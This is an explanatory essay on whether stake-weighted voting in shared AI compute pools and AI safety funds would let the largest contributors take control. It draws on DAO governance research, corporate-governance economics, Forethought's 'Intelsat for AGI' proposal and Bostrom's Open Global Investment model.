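# Voting by stake in shared AI compute pools and AI safety funds: would the largest holders take control?

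## What voting by stake means and where AI bodies might use it

Stake-weighted voting gives each member of a body votes in proportion to what it owns, has paid in or has locked up. Companies have long voted this way, and many blockchain projects and some international organisations do too. Some people who want governments or firms to share the computers behind advanced AI would use the same rule to govern those computers.

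Suppose four states build an AI data centre for €5 billion. State A pays €2 billion, B pays €1.5 billion, C pays €1 billion and D pays €500 million. Their votes are proportional to what they paid, so A has 40%, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. A and B together can pass anything that needs a simple majority, even if C and D object, and C and D may see little reason to attend meetings. Would A and B end up running the centre for their own benefit?

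The EU already has rules for something close to voting by stake in its planned "AI gigafactories". Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU holds half the votes on decisions about a gigafactory's public oversight body, and the states that commit money to the gigafactory divide the other half in proportion to their commitments. Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026) reports that five companies, including Nokia and Telia, have joined to bid for one gigafactory, with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

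### What counts as a stake

The stake is whatever the rule counts. If member *i* has a stake of $s_i$, its share of the votes is

$$v_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The formula is the same everywhere, but what goes into $s$ and how a member can get more of it vary a good deal.

| Body | What usually counts as stake | How a member gets more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Shares | Buys shares from the company or from another holder |
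| DAO | Tokens | Buys or borrows tokens, or persuades other holders to delegate theirs |
| Treaty body | Paid-in capital, or measured use of a shared service | Pays in more under terms the members have agreed, or uses the service more |
| Compute pool | Money, or chips and running costs at an agreed value | Commits more money or hardware |

A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body that uses software on a blockchain to apply its rules and run its treasury. Its members usually vote with tokens, which are tradeable digital units recorded on that blockchain. Each token normally gives one vote, and the major DAOs together manage more than $8 billion, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026). Anyone with enough money can buy tokens, often without the other holders knowing who the buyer is. States in a treaty body can seldom buy votes this way, which is one reason to be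 careful about applying lessons from DAOs to governments.

A body that weights votes by money can count what members promise or what they have actually paid. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, which also handles the gigafactories, counts the money that states commit to each supercomputer. Under its statutes, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, contributions in kind count only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand. A pool that gave votes for chips would need a similar valuer, since chips lose value quickly and their owners would have a reason to overvalue them. SESAR 3, a European partnership on air traffic management, counts what most of its members actually pay. But its voting rules (SESAR 3 JU, 2024) also guarantee at least 25% of the votes each to the EU and the air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, and at least 10% to civil users of airspace.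 So a body can weight votes by stake and still guarantee a share of them to members who pay little.

Holders can assign their votes to a delegate without giving up ownership of their stake. Turnout is the share of all existing votes that members cast on a decision. A quorum is the minimum vote needed for a decision to count. A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds or 75%.

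Delegation changes the arithmetic in a simple way. On the blockchain Cardano, for example, a delegate *d* votes with its own stake plus the stake of everyone who has chosen it, which *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) writes as

$$W'(d) = W(d) + \sum_{a:\,D(a)=d} W(a)$$

where $W$ is a holder's own stake and $D(a)$ is the delegate that holder *a* has picked. A delegate who owns 1% of the tokens can therefore vote with 10%, if others who own 9% have signed up.

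How uncast votes are counted matters at least as much. Suppose that, of the same four states, A votes yes, B votes no, and C and D don't vote. If the rule is a majority of votes cast, A wins with 40 out of 70, or about 57%. If the rule is 75% of all votes, including those of absent members, A loses with 40%. The EU chose this second rule for the gigafactory votes that are weighted by money. Cardano's rule lies in between. A delegate who abstains is left out of the count, but an active delegate who fails to vote counts as a no.

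### Why anyone would pool AI compute

Compute is short for computing power, and frontier AI compute is what developers need to build and run the most capable current models. It consists of thousands of specialised chips connected in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, is the stage of development that uses the most compute, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

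They also point out properties of compute that make it easier to govern than data or algorithms. Two of these matter for voting. An operator can keep people off a chip much more easily than it can keep them from copying an algorithm, so a pool has something to share out or withhold. Compute is also easy to measure, so members can agree on how much each has contributed and used. One use of compute policy that the paper considers is a joint AI "megaproject", a compute pool on the largest scale, in which several parties pay for chips and data centres and govern or use them in common.

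The main reason to pool compute is its cost. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes clusters within reach of "only a handful of firms and states". The European Commission estimates that one gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026). It hopes to raise over €30 billion for seven of them, two thirds of it from private investors (DW, 2026). Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends hold, a sum few governments could pay alone.

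Pooling can also secure a place in the queue for chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would promise in advance to buy the next generation of leading AI chips. The partners would then build a cluster and train a state-of-the-art model on it. A promise that large needs several signatories, and each will want to know which decisions it has a say in.

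A safety fund is pooled money for research or oversight meant to make AI systems safer. It pays for work on getting models to do what their developers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, tools for looking inside a model, and the salaries of outside inspectors. Much of this costs little compared with a data centre. The case for sharing the cost is that everyone gains from safer systems whether or not they paid, so each potential donor has a reason to let others pay.

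### What the votes would decide

A compute pool routinely has to decide who gets the machines, for how long and on what terms. Members can settle part of this by formula, without a vote. In the gigafactories, for instance, the contributions of the EU and each paying state determine their hours of access. Members still have to agree on the conditions, such as whether small firms get free access or whether security projects get priority.

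At the next level up, someone has to decide which large models the pool will train, which developer will train them and what behaviour to train into them. Forethought proposes a treaty body modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. It classes both the choice of developer and limits on the "model spec", the written statement of how a model should behave, as major decisions. The limits are meant to stop anyone from making the model loyal to one country or one person.

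Members may also vote on how to release a model. They can let the public use it through a website while keeping the model itself private, or they can publish its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. They can reverse the first choice, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This makes a mistaken vote to publish weights permanent, unlike a mistaken vote on access hours, which loses somebody a few months of work.

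Each new member that pays in dilutes the existing members' votes. In the four-state pool, a fifth state that paid in another €5 billion would have half the votes, and A's share would fall from 40% to 20%. A and B therefore have a motive to be selective about new members. They have similar reasons to care about expulsions, the sale of the site and changes to the rules, including the voting rule itself.

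A safety fund would decide on priorities, grants and appointments. EuroHPC, which funds research as well as running machines, is a fair guide to what that involves. Its board adopts a programme for several years ahead, then approves calls for proposals and the share of costs it will cover on each topic. It also approves the list of winning projects, and it appoints and can dismiss the executive director. The board weights votes by money paid for some decisions about the machines, but not for these. The early steps deserve as much attention as the final list. If the programme never mentions independent tests of deployed models, no one will apply to run them, and the fund will in effect have rejected them without a vote.

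### Concentration, control and capture

Critics of token voting often call it "plutocracy", or rule by the rich. The word combines three separate claims: that a few holders have most of the votes (concentration), that those few decide what happens (control), and that they use their control to serve themselves against the body's stated purpose (capture). Evidence for one claim can be quite weak evidence for another.

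Concentration is the easiest to show because it can be calculated from a list of holdings. A common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 when one holder has everything and 0.25 when four holders have a quarter each. Across 52 DAOs, *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) reports a median HHI of 0.252 for the 100 largest delegates. In the median DAO, the five largest delegates had 88.7% of all delegated voting power, and two were enough to pass one half.

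The same figure for the four states is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30. The imaginary pool is more concentrated than the median DAO because it has only four members, and it would score 0.25 even if they all paid the same. Any body with few members will have a high score, so the score alone is weak evidence that anyone dominates it.

Showing that the largest holders have control requires evidence from actual decisions: how often they got their way when the rest opposed them, who wrote the proposals, and which proposals never came to a vote because everyone knew how it would go. *Systematizing DAO Governance* warns that its figures describe the capacity to vote and do not show that large delegates act together. If A and B disagree about most things, their joint 70% hardly matters, and C's vote often decides the outcome.

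A holder can also gain control without a large stake. According to *Concave is the New Linear*, typically only about 5% of circulating tokens are used in a DAO's votes. At that turnout, someone with slightly more than 2.5% of the tokens can outvote all other participants combined, provided the quorum is low enough for the decision to stand. The DAO Indexed Finance nearly lost treasury money through a proposal because so few members were paying attention. According to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), a prominent member raised the alarm and many holders voted the proposal down at the last minute.

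Founders may deliberately give one member control. In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and so could settle most questions alone, though major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. This would not necessarily amount to capture, since a dominant member might run the pool as its founders intended.

Showing that a large holder has captured a body requires comparing what the body did with its purpose. For example, a pool set up to serve universities might sell its best compute hours below cost to a large holder's own companies, or a safety fund might stop paying for tests that embarrass its largest donor. Even then, it helps to ask what another voting rule would have produced. A body that gives every member one vote can also neglect its purpose, and a large payer sometimes blocks a bad idea that the small ones like.

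People take one of three positions on stake-weighted voting in AI bodies. The first is that the largest holders would take control and use it for themselves, while most small holders stopped voting. The second is that those who can afford the chips will not pay for a shared project unless their money gives them votes. Forethought's plan is close to this position. The third is that money should not buy votes. Garrido-Merchán comes close to this by adopting a principle from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared fisheries and irrigation systems, that most of the people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them.

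## The case that the largest holders would take control

Vitalik Buterin makes the fullest version of the critics' case in his 2021 essay "Moving Beyond Coin-Voting Governance", which also appears in his book *Proof of Stake* (2022). Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain that many DAOs run on. He thinks blockchain projects often need formal votes, for instance to pay for research that everyone uses and nobody has much reason to fund. But he objects to giving votes only to people who hold coins (his word for tokens), in proportion to how many they hold.

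Buterin argues that some of the problems arise even when everyone is honest. A small holder hardly affects the result, so it has little reason to study a proposal. Paying people to vote doesn't help much, because they can collect the payment without reading anything. A few wealthy holders can get what they want far more easily, and they may own stakes in other projects that gain or lose from the decision. People who use the system but hold no coins have no vote, so decisions tend to favour whatever raises the coin's price. Buterin worries even more about attackers who buy or borrow votes.

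### Why small holders stay away

The economist Anthony Downs (1957) argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that most citizens are rational to remain ignorant of politics. In a large electorate, such as a national one, a single vote almost never changes the result, so even a small effort to become informed outweighs the voter's expected gain. Citizens would all benefit from an informed electorate, but each would get that benefit whether or not they had become informed themselves.

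Shareholders in a large company are in much the same position. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means describes how the Cities Service Company sold one firm $1 million of special preferred shares in 1929. Those shares carried 27% of the votes, and the rest were spread among about 378,000 holders of common stock and 81,000 holders of other preferred stock. Means judged that the 27% gave virtual control over assets of about $1 billion because the other holders were so scattered.

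For a body that votes by stake, the condition for holder *i* to inform itself and vote is

$$p_i \times G_i > c$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that its vote decides the matter, $G_i$ is what it gains if the better option wins, and $c$ is the cost of finding out which option is better. When the condition fails, the holder stays away. This is rational apathy.

Suppose a pool is choosing between two contractors, and the better one is worth €100 million more to the members, who share the gain in proportion to their stakes. Finding out which is better takes €20,000, or a few weeks of a specialist's time. To get a value for $p_i$, assume that before holder *i* votes, the margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% of all votes in favor of one contractor to 20% in favor of the other. A holder with 10% of the votes then tips the result one time in four.

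| | Holder of 0.01% | Holder of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Own gain if the better option wins | €10,000 | €10 million |
| Expected gain from an informed vote | €2.50 | €2.5 million |
| Cost of informing itself | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The large holder has 1,000 times the stake but a million times the expected gain from an informed vote, because the chance of deciding the outcome and the amount at risk both grow in proportion to the stake. With these numbers, an informed vote becomes worthwhile at a stake of about 0.9%.

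Suppose 9,000 holders of 0.01% each, with 90% of the votes between them, face that one holder of 10%. If each paid €2.22 towards a single analyst and they all voted on the analyst's advice, they could secure €10,000 apiece. But any one of them would get the same €10,000 if the others paid, so each has a reason not to pay. The theory predicts that few small holders will vote, but not that none will, since a single small vote would decide the matter if nobody else voted. Small holders could also delegate their votes to someone who does the reading for them. Buterin called this an "honorable and worthy experiment" but took no position on how well it would work.

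A fairly small stake can decide a vote even when holders vote with half of all tokens, far more than is typical in a DAO. In an example from *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), large holders with just 12.6% of all tokens can defeat a proposal that the smaller holders who vote favour by two to one. The smaller holders cast 37.4% of all tokens, roughly 24.9% for and 12.5% against, so the large holders' votes bring the total against to 25.1%, just enough to defeat the proposal.

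A pool of four governments, where even the smallest member has 10%, seems safe from these problems when information costs little. But judging whether a new AI model is safe to release may take a team of specialists with access to the model. If that costs €2 million, the break-even stake in the example rises from 0.9% to about 9%, and State D, with its 10%, would only just find an informed vote worthwhile.

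A member that can't afford its own experts will rely on someone else's. Downs saw this as a source of unequal influence even where everyone has one vote, because people with the resources to inform hesitant voters pick the facts that suit them. If State A employs most of the engineers who understand the pool's models, its briefing papers may give it more influence than its 40% of the votes.

### Votes without ownership

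Defenders of voting by stake often say that people with money in a project will vote carefully because they lose if it fails. Buterin replies that a token combines a right to share in the project's income with a right to vote, and that holders can separate the two quite easily.

The simplest way to vote without risking a loss on the tokens is to borrow them. A trader deposits one cryptocurrency as security, borrows a project's tokens, votes with them, then returns them with interest. If the vote wrecks the project, the lender bears the loss in the tokens' value. Exchanges that store customers' tokens can also vote with them, and Buterin cites evidence that some have done so. Some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens for a time, but holders can get round the lock-up by placing tokens with an intermediary that votes with them and gives the holders a tradeable substitute.

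An attacker can also bribe holders for their votes. If a bad decision costs each holder $D$, and one vote has a chance $p$ of deciding the result, a holder gains by accepting any bribe $B$ larger than $D \times p$. With 1,000 equal holders, the sale still harms the group if $B$ is smaller than $1{,}000 \times D \times p$. For example, if $D$ is €1,000 and $p$ is 1%, selling a vote costs the seller an expected €10, so a bribe of €11 is enough. An attacker could buy 501 votes for about €5,500 and pass a decision that costs the holders €1 million in total.

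Buterin concedes that there had been far fewer cases of bribery than this arithmetic suggests. He credits community spirit, immature markets for borrowing tokens, and the fact that a few large holders who know each other own so much. The last explanation implies that trying to fix token voting by spreading tokens more widely could make bribery more common. Fábrega and colleagues prove a similar result in their own model, where the risk of systematic bribery rises as a DAO becomes less centralised. Buterin concluded that the voting rule has to change. In January 2026 he again called token-holder voting inefficient and vulnerable to capture, as The Block reported in *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

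Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If a pool gave votes for contributed chips and counted rented ones, a developer could rent more before an important decision and give them up afterwards. The chips' owner, not the developer, would bear the loss if the chips fell in value.

### Who would hold the largest stakes in AI

Ownership of AI chips is already very unequal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around 25% of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

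All five are American companies. Figures on ownership by country are harder to find, but training compute gives some idea of the pattern. Dror Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* has a chart, updated in August 2026, based on Epoch's database of notable models. It shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. The chart covers only models in that database, so it doesn't show how many chips each country has.

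If every owner put the same fraction of its chips into a worldwide pool, and votes were proportional to chips contributed, Google would have about a quarter of the votes. The five companies together would have 71%, more than the two-thirds majority that Forethought's plan requires for major decisions. Nobody has proposed exactly this pool, and founders could choose who gets a vote, as the EU has for its gigafactories. Still, a pool would need a great deal of money or hardware to train the largest models, and a handful of companies have most of the hardware.

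These companies are rivals, so they would rarely vote together on who gets machine time, but they might well vote together on a proposal to cap the size of training runs. Because rivals can form a bloc on some questions, Fábrega and colleagues measure decentralisation by grouping voters whose interests closely match, instead of counting each holder separately.

Returns from the pool could then make the largest stakes larger. If a holder with 20% earned 10% a year and reinvested it all for more votes, while the other members spent their returns, its share would reach 39% after ten years and pass one half in the fifteenth. If everyone reinvested at the same rate, the shares would never change, so this part of the case depends on large holders being more able or willing to reinvest.

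There is some reason to expect the largest holders in an AI compute pool to take control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. A company that uses its pool hours on a commercial model can buy more chips with the income, which a university using them for malaria research usually can't do. The founders could stop companies from turning this income into more votes by refusing to sell extra votes, but they would then lose a source of money for the next data centre.

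The critics' most serious point about AI is that a shared body may exist partly to restrain its own members, for instance by delaying a release until outsiders have tested the model. The members that build the largest models would lose the most from such a delay, and if they also paid the most into the body, they would have the most votes on it. Shareholders in a company are less divided because they mostly want the company to become more valuable.

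Suppose a delay would cost a developer €500 million in sales and spare the world €5 billion in expected harm. If the developer would bear 2% of that harm itself, waiting saves it €100 million but loses it €500 million, so it votes against the delay. Most of the people who would bear the other 98% own no chips and have no vote. Buterin objects that coin voting ignores everyone except coin holders, and voting by stake in a compute pool would likewise ignore nearly the whole population. Nathan Schneider, the media scholar who edited Buterin's book, argues more broadly in *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* that designers who govern through economic incentives also need political institutions that can take account of things other than money.

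### Would a large holder look after the rest?

Large holders can also help the others by checking that a pool's managers aren't wasting its money, which a holder of 0.01% won't do. In *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, Shleifer and Vishny (1986) consider a company with many small owners, where monitoring the managers may cost any one of them more than they would gain. A large minority shareholder partly solves this problem because its own share of the improvement can cover the cost of monitoring, and the small owners benefit for free. In the contractor example, whenever the 10% holder's informed vote changes the result, that holder gains €10 million and everyone else gains €90 million in total.

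This is the best objection to the critics, and the same two economists reviewed the evidence for it in *A Survey of Corporate Governance* (1997). In Japan, firms with large shareholders were more likely than others to replace managers after poor results. In Germany, bank shareholders with large holdings improved companies' performance. Removing the large holders may leave the managers in charge. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, following Berle and Means, say this is the case at many large American companies, where managers own little of the firm and shareholders are too dispersed to make them maximise its value.

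Critics reply that monitoring helps the other members only where their interests coincide with the large holder's. Much of the support for this comes from the same 1997 survey. A large investor can use its control to pay itself, for instance by having the company do business with other firms it owns. The temptation is greatest when its share of the votes far exceeds its share of the profits, as it does when someone borrows tokens to vote. Small investors who expect such treatment may refuse to invest at all. How often it happens seems to vary by country. Studies of Sweden and the United States found no evidence of substantial losses to small shareholders, while less rigorous evidence from Italy suggested a bigger problem. A new AI pool would have to write its own protections and find a court to enforce them.

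A holder with a medium-sized stake can need less incentive to force through a harmful proposal than one with a small or very large stake. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models a large holder that can pass a proposal which benefits itself and harms everyone else. The holder goes ahead if its private gain exceeds its own share of the harm plus the trading costs of getting the votes it lacks. Suppose the proposal would cost the members €100 million and needs half the votes, and all the others oppose it. A holder of 10% would bear €10 million of the harm and might spend €80 million to get another 40% of the votes, because heavy buying drives up the price, so it needs a private gain of more than €90 million. A holder of 90% needs no extra votes but bears €90 million of the harm, so it needs the same gain. A holder of 40% bears €40 million of the harm and might pay only €5 million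 for the missing 10%, so it needs a gain of just over €45 million.

The paper's data on 570 DAOs fit this pattern. Growth was slowest where a large holder had a middling share. Struggling projects may lose their small holders first, which would produce a similar correlation. But the results also held in an analysis that used free token handouts to predict concentration, which makes that explanation less likely.

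Monitoring is probably worth more in a compute pool than in a DAO. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) observes that DAOs partly avoid the usual conflict between owners and managers but not the one between large and small holders. A data centre, however, has managers and contractors who can waste a lot of money. State A, with 40% of the four-state pool, would have good reason to watch the electricity bill, and the other three states would save money when it did. State A would have much less reason to object if the managers gave one of its own companies an easy safety test.

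## The case that money must carry votes or there will be no pool

Suppose the four states adopt one vote per member, as the critics advise. State A still pays €2 billion of the €5 billion, but it now has a quarter of the votes, the same as D, which pays €500 million. A could instead spend its €2 billion on a smaller centre at home and make every decision itself. B, C and D would then have €3 billion between them. The European Commission thinks a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, so there would probably be no pool.

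Defenders of stake-weighted voting argue that the members whose money or chips matter most are also the ones best able to do without the others, and will stay out if the others can outvote them whenever they like. They say a weighted body should therefore be compared with what would happen if the talks failed, not with an equal-vote body that the largest contributor would never have joined. In frontier AI, failed talks could well leave a single government or company deciding alone.

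How much control does A need? Let $P$ be what the pool would be worth to A if A always got its way, $S$ what its own centre would be worth, and $L$ what A loses each time the others outvote it on something important. If A expects to lose $k$ such votes, it should join when

$$P - kL > S$$

If $P$ is €4 billion, $S$ is €3 billion and $L$ is €250 million, A gains by joining as long as it expects to lose fewer than four important votes. A therefore needs enough control to keep $k$ low, but not votes in exact proportion to its money. The more it gains from pooling, the less control it needs. The other states can improve their position by bringing something A lacks, which raises $P$, or by making it harder for A to build alone, which lowers $S$.

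### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan, which would give the United States 52% of the votes, follows this reasoning closely. The philosopher Will MacAskill wrote it as a best guess and expects many of its details to be wrong. An international body would hire one or more companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

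MacAskill calls the body "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation whose members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Other writers had mostly taken the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, which makes a satellite business a closer match.

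Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply things chipmakers can't do without. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list, despite its chip industry, to make China more likely to join later.

| Who holds the equity | Share | Does it carry votes? |
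|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Only if the buyer is a country |

A country is in good standing if it hasn't trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Companies can buy equity and collect their share of the profits, but they get no votes or board seats. MacAskill keeps them off the board to make the project more legitimate and acceptable to governments. A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat. The eight smaller founders would average just under 2%, so New Zealand might not qualify.

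The founders pay in proportion to their equity, while countries in good standing seem to get their equity free. If buyers bought the whole 23% at the same price, the United States would pay 52/90 of the cost, or about 58%. On a $1 trillion training run, it would save roughly $420 billion compared with paying for it alone. If nobody bought any, it would pay 52/67, or 78%, and save much less.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries can secure most of the benefits of an international project by having real influence over a fairly small number of decisions. Leaving the rest to the United States makes American agreement more likely and keeps the project from getting stuck in bureaucracy. The United States would therefore face a small $k$ in the formula.

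The major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and limiting what its developers may train it to do. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five other founders to agree, however few votes they had.

The plain-English draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits the founders' condition and requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. This looks like an oversight. If one country bought 15% of the equity, it and the United States could together pass a major decision even if all eight of the other founders opposed it. Amendments to the treaty are also major decisions, so the two countries could change the rules as well.

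### What stops the host from taking over

Half of the project's computing would be on American soil. MacAskill worries that the United States might take control of the data centres once AGI existed, and the other founders couldn't prevent that by voting. He therefore adds two physical safeguards. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of six of the nine, with New Zealand counting as much as the United States whatever it had paid.

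These safeguards protect the smaller founders better than their 15% of the equity does, but both have problems. MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept the kill switches, so he suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. He proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible". One difficulty is that a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so once the founders agreed to run it, the American data centres might have a usable copy. The draft treaty omits both safeguards, which leaves the smaller founders with little besides their votes.

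### Why the United States might join

MacAskill argues that the United States has reason to join mostly because of what the other countries could contribute. Besides money, they could supply researchers who might refuse to help a project that America wholly controlled. Some of the best American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project than a purely national one, and to accept its strict security. The countries that supply chips could give the project first access to new ones and promise not to supply countries that broke the rules.

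The other countries could also make it harder for the United States to act alone. Those that supply chips could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to sell them to China instead. Governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project, much as European countries set up Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

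He admits that many of these threats are far from anything governments would consider today. They become more plausible if leaders come to believe that AGI is close and could soon lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). But he thinks American leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did. In that case the main attraction is sharing the cost, and the others have less to threaten with.

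The smaller founders' leverage also may not last. The United States needs Dutch and Japanese equipment while it is building the data centres. If the project succeeds, the United States may be able to replace that equipment much more easily, which would raise $S$ just when the most important votes are due. A bargain that suited everyone at the start would then depend on whether the others could still enforce it.

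MacAskill thinks the smaller founders would join because staying out would be worse for them. If the United States or its companies built AGI alone, these smaller countries might have no control over it and little share in the benefits. That gives them a good reason to accept the deal, but it also leaves them in no position to bargain for many votes.

Countries outside the founding group would get even less. The nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just over two thirds, so if they agreed they could pass any major decision against all the other members combined. MacAskill encourages China to join, but it is hard to see why China would give up its own frontier models to be permanently in the minority.

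### Why not count people, or countries?

A defender of the plan still has to explain why votes should follow money. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses the possibility that the first AGI project becomes powerful enough to be in effect a world government. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by growing its population quickly, because AGI might make it possible to create digital citizens or raise children with robots. Forethought therefore wants countries to have fixed, unequal voting weights.

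These are good arguments for fixing the weights, but they don't show that the weights should depend on money. The founders could use each country's population on the day the treaty was signed, and later growth wouldn't change the weights. But the United States has about 4% of the world's people and would never agree to 4% of the votes. The case for tying votes to money therefore depends almost entirely on feasibility. Forethought warns that pushing hard for global democracy could make the United States more likely to act alone, which could lead to something like autocracy.

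Forethought also argues that the loss from leaving most people out may be smaller than it seems. Going from one person in charge to 100 million people with a say multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a reasonable way to think about the range of moral views represented, since the first few countries probably add more variety than the last few. It is much less convincing about fairness, because the second step brings in over 7 billion people, each with as much at stake as anyone in the first group.

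Another argument is that including everyone might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, only 31% did.

MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but accepts it because it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. The arrangement would also be temporary, as members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI arriving or by 2045, whichever came first. He has since become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to make AI do what people intend.

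### A company that anyone can invest in

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and let investors all over the world buy their shares. Governments would set the safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom sees this as an improved version of the current arrangement, in which investors abroad can already buy shares in Google's parent company and Meta.

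In his main example, a single "AGI Corp" is based in the United States. Private individuals, charities and government investment funds buy its shares, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one foreign country. The company may issue several classes of share that all earn profits but carry different votes. A Class A share might have one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, while Class B and Class C might be only for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties could receive Class C shares.

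Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrations and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. But share classes like these could easily have the opposite effect. If founders held 1% of the shares, all in Class C, and everybody else held Class A, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. They would also have the sort of gap between votes and profits that most tempts controlling holders to run a company for their own benefit.

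Shareholders' decisions would still be subject to government regulation, which Bostrom calls "the other half" of the picture. The United States could stop AGI Corp from selling an unsafe product, or halt development until the company met certain standards. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom describes this as a "dual veto", meaning that a project goes ahead only if both the company and its host government are in favour.

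This partly answers the critics' example of a developer that votes against a costly safety delay. Under Bostrom's model, the shareholders could vote to release an AI system at once, and the government could still make them wait. People who bear the risk but own no shares would have some protection, provided they lived in the host country or in one whose rules the company couldn't ignore. But Bostrom concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very fast. He suggests placing government officials inside the company or setting up a board to monitor it continuously.

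### Why Bostrom prefers shareholders to a treaty

MacAskill's plan needs governments to sign a treaty and raise hundreds of billions of dollars. Bostrom's could start under existing company law with private money, and today's AI companies would probably prefer it to nationalisation or a new international rival. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries might prefer a treaty body, because it would seem more legitimate and because the United States would be less likely to tax their share of the profits.

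Bostrom also thinks that the United States might respect property rights more reliably than a treaty. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war. But Congress cut the allies off in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense, as Bostrom recounts in a later version of the paper. Foreign shareholders, however, can sue in American courts under a constitution that requires compensation when the government takes property. If rich and powerful Americans also owned shares, they too would have reason to oppose a seizure.

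Like MacAskill, he would consider physical safeguards, but no single country could use them alone. For example, nine countries might each hold a digital key and regularly send a signal to the data centres, which would keep running as long as they received at least four signals. Six countries would then have to stop sending signals at the same time to shut the machines down.

Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would have very little influence over AGI Corp, but he points out that a nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who aren't American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90–0.92 for the world's shareholdings and at 0.96 for an American project, even if every American had an equal say in it.

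The comparison works better for profits than for votes. It assumes that influence over AGI Corp would be spread like share ownership in general, which would be far from true if the founders had 91% of the votes. Many people also own shares through fund managers, who vote on their behalf. Bostrom notes that three of these firms control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies. He likens this to citizens electing representatives, but savers who dislike how a fund votes can't vote its managers out and can only move their money elsewhere.

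MacAskill and Bostrom disagree most clearly on this point. Forethought objects that if a private company built an AGI powerful enough to govern the world, power would end up with its chief executive or its largest shareholders, who probably represent a small part of society. It also expects that the government would take over such a company anyway, hastily and without involving other countries. Bostrom worries instead that a project run by one government could escape democratic control, and he wants a company and a government that can each stop the other.

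### The debate over Open Global Investment
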